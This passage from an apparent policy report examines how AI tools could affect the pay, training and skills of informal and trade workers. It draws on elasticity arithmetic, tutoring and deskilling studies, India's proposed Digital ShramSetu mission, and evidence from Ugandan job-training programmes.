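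The Bank sees easier entry into skilled work as a way to relieve worker shortages. A junior farm adviser with an AI tool could identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to take a trained agronomist. The Bank concedes that experienced workers' pay could fall, but expects little or no drop in developing countries, because customers there are likely to buy much more when prices fall.

A short calculation shows how much depends on that expectation. Suppose an app that finds faults lets each mechanic do *a* times as many repairs an hour and draws in *n* times as many mechanics, all working the same hours as before. If labour is the only cost and the elasticity of demand is ε, then:

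new hourly pay ÷ old hourly pay = a^(1 − 1/ε) × n^(−1/ε)

The next table uses an app that raises repairs per hour by 20 percent.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in pay with no new mechanics | Change in pay with 20% more mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17% | −42% |
| 1 | No change | −17% |
| 2 | +10% | No change |

The Bank is right that incumbents needn't lose if the elasticity of demand is 2, but at an elasticity of 1 they lose a sixth of their pay. Demand for repairs may well be even less elastic, since a rider whose chain breaks has to fix it at almost any price. The Bank argues in general terms that demand is elastic but doesn't measure it for particular trades, so a union should look at how its own members' customers respond to prices.

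Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, weigh the same two forces across 923 American occupations. They had language models rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without AI. In their simulation, low-wage workers gain a little because some competitors leave for better jobs that AI has made easier to enter. Wage inequality between occupations still rises overall, since productivity grows most in expert jobs. A street trader in Lagos would benefit in the same way only if there were enough better jobs for other traders to move into.

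Evidence from actual hiring is just starting to appear. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of job postings in 39 countries, which found that advertised wages rose where automation left workers with the more expert tasks, but not where it left them with the easier ones. They also cite Brazilian research which found that AI used in production increased the employment of low-skilled and young workers. Neither result shows what happened to informal workers' incomes.

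Lokshin (2026), in *It was never the keyboard*, argues that knowledge of a trade is becoming more valuable because AI can't supply the ability to direct its work and judge the result. The Kenyan trial of an AI business mentor gives his view some support, since stronger business owners seemed to make better use of similar advice. A mechanic who knows how a worn clutch sounds can reject a wrong diagnosis before he buys a part. Courses should therefore keep teaching diagnosis and spend less time on manuals and fault codes that workers can look up on a phone. The mechanic's advantage will shrink if AI becomes accurate enough that he rarely needs to correct it.

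### Learning a trade from a phone

An AI tutor is attractive mainly because a tiler's helper can use it after work without losing a day's pay. It might explain why tiles crack, ask him to estimate the adhesive for a bathroom and check a photograph of his practice wall. It can't guide his hand as he cuts, and he still needs tiles to practise on.

Few researchers have measured what AI tutors do for manual trades, and the closest good evidence is from surgery. In a 2022 trial at McGill University in Canada, Ali Fazlollahi and colleagues had 70 medical students practise removing a simulated brain tumour. Students taught by an AI tutor performed better than those taught remotely by an expert. The simulator recorded their hand movements precisely, so the tutor could correct the force and position of each instrument. In a later study by the same group, students became safer on the measures the tutor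 taught but slower and less efficient on others.

Simulators can also help in ordinary trades. In a small American study led by Richard Stone, welding students who did half their training in virtual reality earned more certifications and used less metal than those who trained only with real equipment. That simulator predates generative AI. A college in Kampala would have to compare its price with the cost of steel, gas and electricity.

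Whether learners keep a skill depends on how they use the AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that AI helped weaker users most when it passed on expertise they lacked or did tasks it could do reliably. In one of the studies, customer service agents, many of them in the Philippines, used an assistant trained on the conversations of the company's best agents. Novices improved most. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains when it was out of service, which suggests they had learned from it.

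Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the opposite when they tested GPT-4 for mathematics practice with nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 percent worse when they later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss. The World Bank cites similar evidence from China, where pupils who used generative AI had better homework marks but worse results in class exams.

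Experienced workers may also lose skills they stop using. In Poland, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22 percent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. A mechanic who lets an app find every fault could similarly lose the ability to find faults himself, and he would notice only when he had to work without the app.

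*The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024) warns that if AI lowers the pay for expertise, workers may not spend the time or money to acquire it. An apprentice who expects an app to diagnose problems has less reason to spend three years on low pay learning to do so himself. If many apprentices leave early, the trade will eventually have few people who can tell when the app is wrong.

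Trade schools can guard against some of this. An apprentice could write down his own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and spend one day a week without the phone. He should also take the final test without AI, unless he will always have it at work. These precautions cost little, and a school could test them by randomly assigning some classes to an AI tutor that gives hints and others to one that gives answers.

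### India's proposed national mission

India has the most ambitious plan for bringing such tools to informal workers. In October 2025, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published its *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, which proposes a national mission called Digital ShramSetu for the country's 490 million informal workers. The prime minister would chair the mission's governing body, and pilots would begin in eight to ten states.

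The roadmap illustrates its ideas with individual workers. Lata, a weaver in Lucknow, would ask in her own dialect why her threads keep breaking and learn new patterns on a virtual loom. Aman, an electrician in Patna, would upload a customer's photograph of a fault and get a list of tools to bring. Bindu, a home health aide in Rajkot, has years of experience but no formal proof of it. Past employers and training institutes would issue digitally signed records of her work and skills, which she could show to a new client or a lender.

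The records address the same problem as the Ugandan certificates and could start with simple technology. They would need a way to correct mistakes, or one unfair entry could follow Bindu from job to job. Other parts of the plan are much further off, including augmented reality glasses, inspection robots for electricians and solar-powered suits that help farmers lift. NITI Aayog assumes that hardware costs will fall by about 80 percent in five years and that workers will have reliable internet access.

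| Target for informal workers | 2025 | 2035 | 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,800 | $5,500 | $14,500 |
| Output per hour | $5 | $15 | $49 |
| Women's participation in the workforce | 15% | 25% | 42% |
| Social security coverage | 48% | 80% | 100% |

To reach the 2035 target, incomes would have to grow nearly 12 percent a year for a decade. NITI Aayog projects about $3,200 on current trends, so AI and the rest of the mission would have to add the other $2,300. No trial of a tool or course for informal workers comes close to supporting an effect that large across a whole workforce. The $5 an hour figure is not a wage, since it would come to $10,000 over a 2,000-hour year, more than five times the stated current income.

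Suryamurthy writes in *NITI Aayog’s Roadmap Aims to Formalize India’s 490 Million Informal Workers* that the goal is to bring nearly all of India's informal workers into the formal economy by 2047. The roadmap's own target is lower and would still leave the informal sector with a 40 percent share.

The proposal had no funding and left a drafting committee to write the mission's charter and assess how to finance it. At the Ugandan price of $470 a place, a college course for all 490 million workers would cost about $230 billion, which is why phone tutors are appealing. State governments and charities should look for an approved budget, named pilot states and a trial with a comparison group before they plan around the mission. The mission's proposed measures include changes in workers' incomes, which are worth tracking, and the number of partnership agreements signed, which is a poor measure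 of whether anyone earns more.

### When there are no jobs to train for

Critics argue that training programmes can't help where there are too few jobs. If a town has 50 openings for tilers and 200 people who want them, training 50 of those people mostly determines who gets hired, much as an AI adviser can move customers from one market stall to another. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found evidence of this in France, where young people who received job-search help gained partly at the expense of those who didn't.

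A second Ugandan experiment shows how a shortage of good jobs affects trainees. *The Search for Good Jobs* followed young jobseekers in the main cities for six years. Those who received vocational training became more optimistic, searched harder and aimed for better firms. Others got the same training plus interviews with such firms. Far fewer firms called them back than they had expected, and they became discouraged, aimed lower and ended up in worse jobs than people who had received only the training. A programme that promises jobs it can't deliver may therefore harm trainees, and it should tell them how many of last year's graduates found work.

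Training can sometimes add jobs. If a contractor turns away bathrooms because he can't find a tiler, one new tiler lets him take the work and hire a helper as well. Training can also let self-employed people sell something new, though they usually need tools as well as skill. In northern Uganda, the government gave groups of young people grants of about $400 a person to pay for training and equipment, mostly in trades such as tailoring and carpentry. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that recipients earned 38 percent more than the comparison group after four years, but the comparison group had caught up by the ninth year.

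A ministry can judge whether a town lacks trained workers or lacks jobs for them by asking employers how long vacancies stay open and how many qualified people apply. If contractors wait weeks for a tiler, a tiling course makes sense. If 40 qualified people answer every advertisement, the money would probably do more good if spent on grants for tools or on public building work that hires the town's existing tilers.
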